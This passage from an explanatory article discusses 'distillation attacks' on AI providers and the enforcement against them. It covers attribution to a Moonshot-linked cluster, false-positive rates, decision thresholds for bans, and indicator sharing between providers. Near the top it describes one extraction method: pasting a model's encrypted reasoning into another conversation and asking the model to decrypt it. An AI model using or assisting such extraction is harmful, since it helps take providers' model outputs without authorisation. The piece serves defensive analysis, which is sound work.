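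The prompts shared a distinctive method. OpenAI gives customers the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and their programs send it back with later requests. Some operators copied the encrypted text into a different conversation and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. Few customers would do this by accident, so the method is good evidence of purpose. It is much weaker evidence of a common actor, because more than one group had the idea. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, security researchers tested a related attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, just as the campaign was starting.

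OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators came from a single actor. It attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, and did not say how many users it contained. Johnson describes these individuals as working on behalf of Moonshot, which is a stronger claim because an employee can act without the company's instructions.

Johnson objects that OpenAI published neither technical evidence nor reasoning for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That is a sensible reason not to name the signal that exposed an operator, because the operator would then change it, but a poor one for withholding the size of the core or whether the evidence identified people, devices or only payments.

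Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, but that denial came before OpenAI's accusation and doesn't address it. Anthropic's report that Moonshot replayed Claude's reasoning across sessions makes the accusation more plausible, especially if the two companies reached their conclusions independently.

### Enforcement and its error rates

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, of 20 November 2026, describes protections on individual requests and investigations of coordinated accounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI had detected several campaigns during the year and acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. The pace rose considerably over the summer. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) explains that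 once OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts.

日本時事新聞 notes that the post gives no rate for legitimate requests blocked by mistake. An error rate for account links would be at least as useful. If OpenAI acted against 10,000 accounts in a week and 1 per cent of them were wrongly linked to the actor, it would penalise the owners of 100 accounts for someone else's conduct.

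Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts. Some bans came less than two hours after an operation began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Reviewing a large cluster by hand takes much longer, so the fastest bans probably depend on linking accounts automatically.

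Anthropic also gives a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* attributes this figure to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The classifier stops fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, but this rate does not measure the share of bans that are wrong. A tenant of the incubator in the earlier example might never trigger the classifier and still lose an account because a neighbour triggered it.

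Nor does a low rate per request guarantee a low rate per customer. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 per cent and errors are independent. A customer who sends 1,000 legitimate requests then has a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors probably concentrate on customers with unusual work, which spares most people but makes repeated alarms on one innocent account more likely. A provider that used any single alarm as a seed would soon be looking for the accomplices of honest customers.

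Some of Anthropic's other measures don't require linking accounts to a single actor. KultureGeek reports that customers with API accounts created since 31 August can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. The restriction applies to honest and dishonest customers alike, and some developers had to change their software.

Customers who persist in extraction attempts face stricter usage limits, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests. This makes probing more expensive, and one laboratory had sent 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. But the article also says that proxy networks use stolen payment methods, so the cards' rightful owners may be billed instead.

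### How certain a provider should be

AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against easy access to their products, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Decision theory turns that balance into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to the operator, *C*_false the cost of acting against an honest customer, and *C*_missed the cost of leaving the operator's account alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pC*_missed. The provider should therefore act when

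*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_missed).

If a wrongful ban is 20 times as harmful as a missed account, the probability threshold for a ban is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The total match weight, including the prior, must therefore exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. In the earlier worked example, a card shared with a seed account gave odds of 147 to 1, which is easily enough if the card is not stolen and does not belong to an incubator.

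Each response needs its own threshold because each does a different amount of harm and prevents a different amount of abuse.

| Response | Cost if the customer is honest | Loss avoided if the account is the operator's | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by an investigator | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Usage cap | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Ban | 20 | 1 | 95% |

*Illustrative costs, with each response compared with doing nothing.*

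A review takes some staff time and intrudes somewhat on the customer's privacy, so a modest suspicion can justify it. A cap slows an honest customer's work but leaves the account open, and it stops only part of an operator's traffic. A ban may shut down a business's product.

These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing, but a provider that can impose a cap should compare a ban with the cap. With the values in the table, a ban does 19 more units of harm to an honest customer than a cap does and prevents only 0.5 more units of abuse. The threshold for choosing a ban over a cap is therefore 19/19.5, or 97.4 per cent, which is higher than the threshold for choosing a ban over doing nothing.

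Better protection of the model's answers has a similar effect. If new safeguards reduced the harm from a missed account by 90 per cent, from 1 unit to 0.1, the threshold for choosing a ban over doing nothing would rise from 95 to 99.5 per cent. Anthropic reported a fall in extraction at least that large, but only for reasoning data. An operator can still collect ordinary answers or use the account for a cyberattack, so the harm from missing it will have fallen by less.

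Serious dangers lower the threshold for a ban. If missing an account could do 100 units of harm, perhaps because its user seems to be working on a pathogen, the formula puts the threshold at 17 per cent. Five out of six people banned at exactly that threshold would be innocent. A short suspension with an immediate review would be easier to defend, since it prevents most of the same harm and hurts an honest customer far less.

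The provider should apply the threshold to each account separately. Suppose a cluster has 90 accounts that each have a 99.9 per cent probability of belonging to the operator and ten that each have a 61 per cent probability. The average is 96 per cent, so a rule for whole clusters would ban all 100 accounts, including about four that belong to strangers. A rule for individual accounts would ban the 90 and send the other ten to an investigator. This assumes the probabilities are accurate, and a provider that has never measured how often its links are correct has little reason to think so.

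A provider needs a separate confidence threshold for publicly naming an organisation. A false accusation can do lasting damage, while staying silent does little harm once the accounts are closed. If a false accusation would do 100 times as much harm as failing to name the right organisation, the provider should be 99 per cent sure before naming one. It can therefore reasonably disrupt a cluster of 15,000 users and attribute only the core to a named organisation.

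### Sharing indicators between providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attacks, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI passed its September findings to the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. It also worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose activity moved through their services. In November it said it shares indicators of compromise directly with other model providers. These indicators are traces that help others recognise the same activity.

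The companies do not publish these indicators. They probably include network addresses, email domains, client fingerprints and prompt patterns, but not card tokens, which differ between merchants. The companies may also be withholding some data from each other. The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that the companies are unsure what antitrust guidance allows them to share.

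A description of an attack is the safest thing to share. OpenAI warned that other companies' models might have the same weakness, and a provider can fix such a flaw without suspecting any particular customer. Sharing indicators that point to accounts is riskier, but it can confirm a link that one provider could not establish alone. Suppose provider A puts the odds that two accounts share an actor at 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Provider B has seen the same two email addresses used alternately on one queue of work, which is ten times as likely if the accounts share an actor than if they don't. The odds become 40 to 1, a probability of 97.6 per cent, and A can justify a ban. Anthropic relied on similar corroboration for some of its February attributions.

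The calculation is valid only if B's evidence is independent of A's. If B suspects the two addresses only because A sent them, A learns nothing from B's report and the odds are still 4 to 1. If A counts the report as confirmation, it will ban both accounts in the mistaken belief that the probability is 97.6 per cent. The same error can occur when both providers buy the same list of proxy addresses or mistake the same reseller for a single customer.

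Sharing can also multiply the harm of a mistake. A customer who successfully appeals to one provider may still be on another's list, without knowing that the list exists. OpenAI recommends that developers align their enforcement standards with partners. This would stop operators from moving to the most lenient provider, but it would also make a wrongly linked customer more likely to lose access everywhere at once.

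Providers can limit this by exchanging observations, such as "these two addresses used one connection on 3 July", instead of verdicts, such as "these accounts belong to Moonshot". The recipient can then judge the evidence without having to trust the sender's conclusion. Each indicator should also carry an expiry date and its original source, so that a company can recognise its own report when it comes back. A sender that discovers an error needs to tell every recipient, and each recipient then has to recheck the accounts it found through that indicator.
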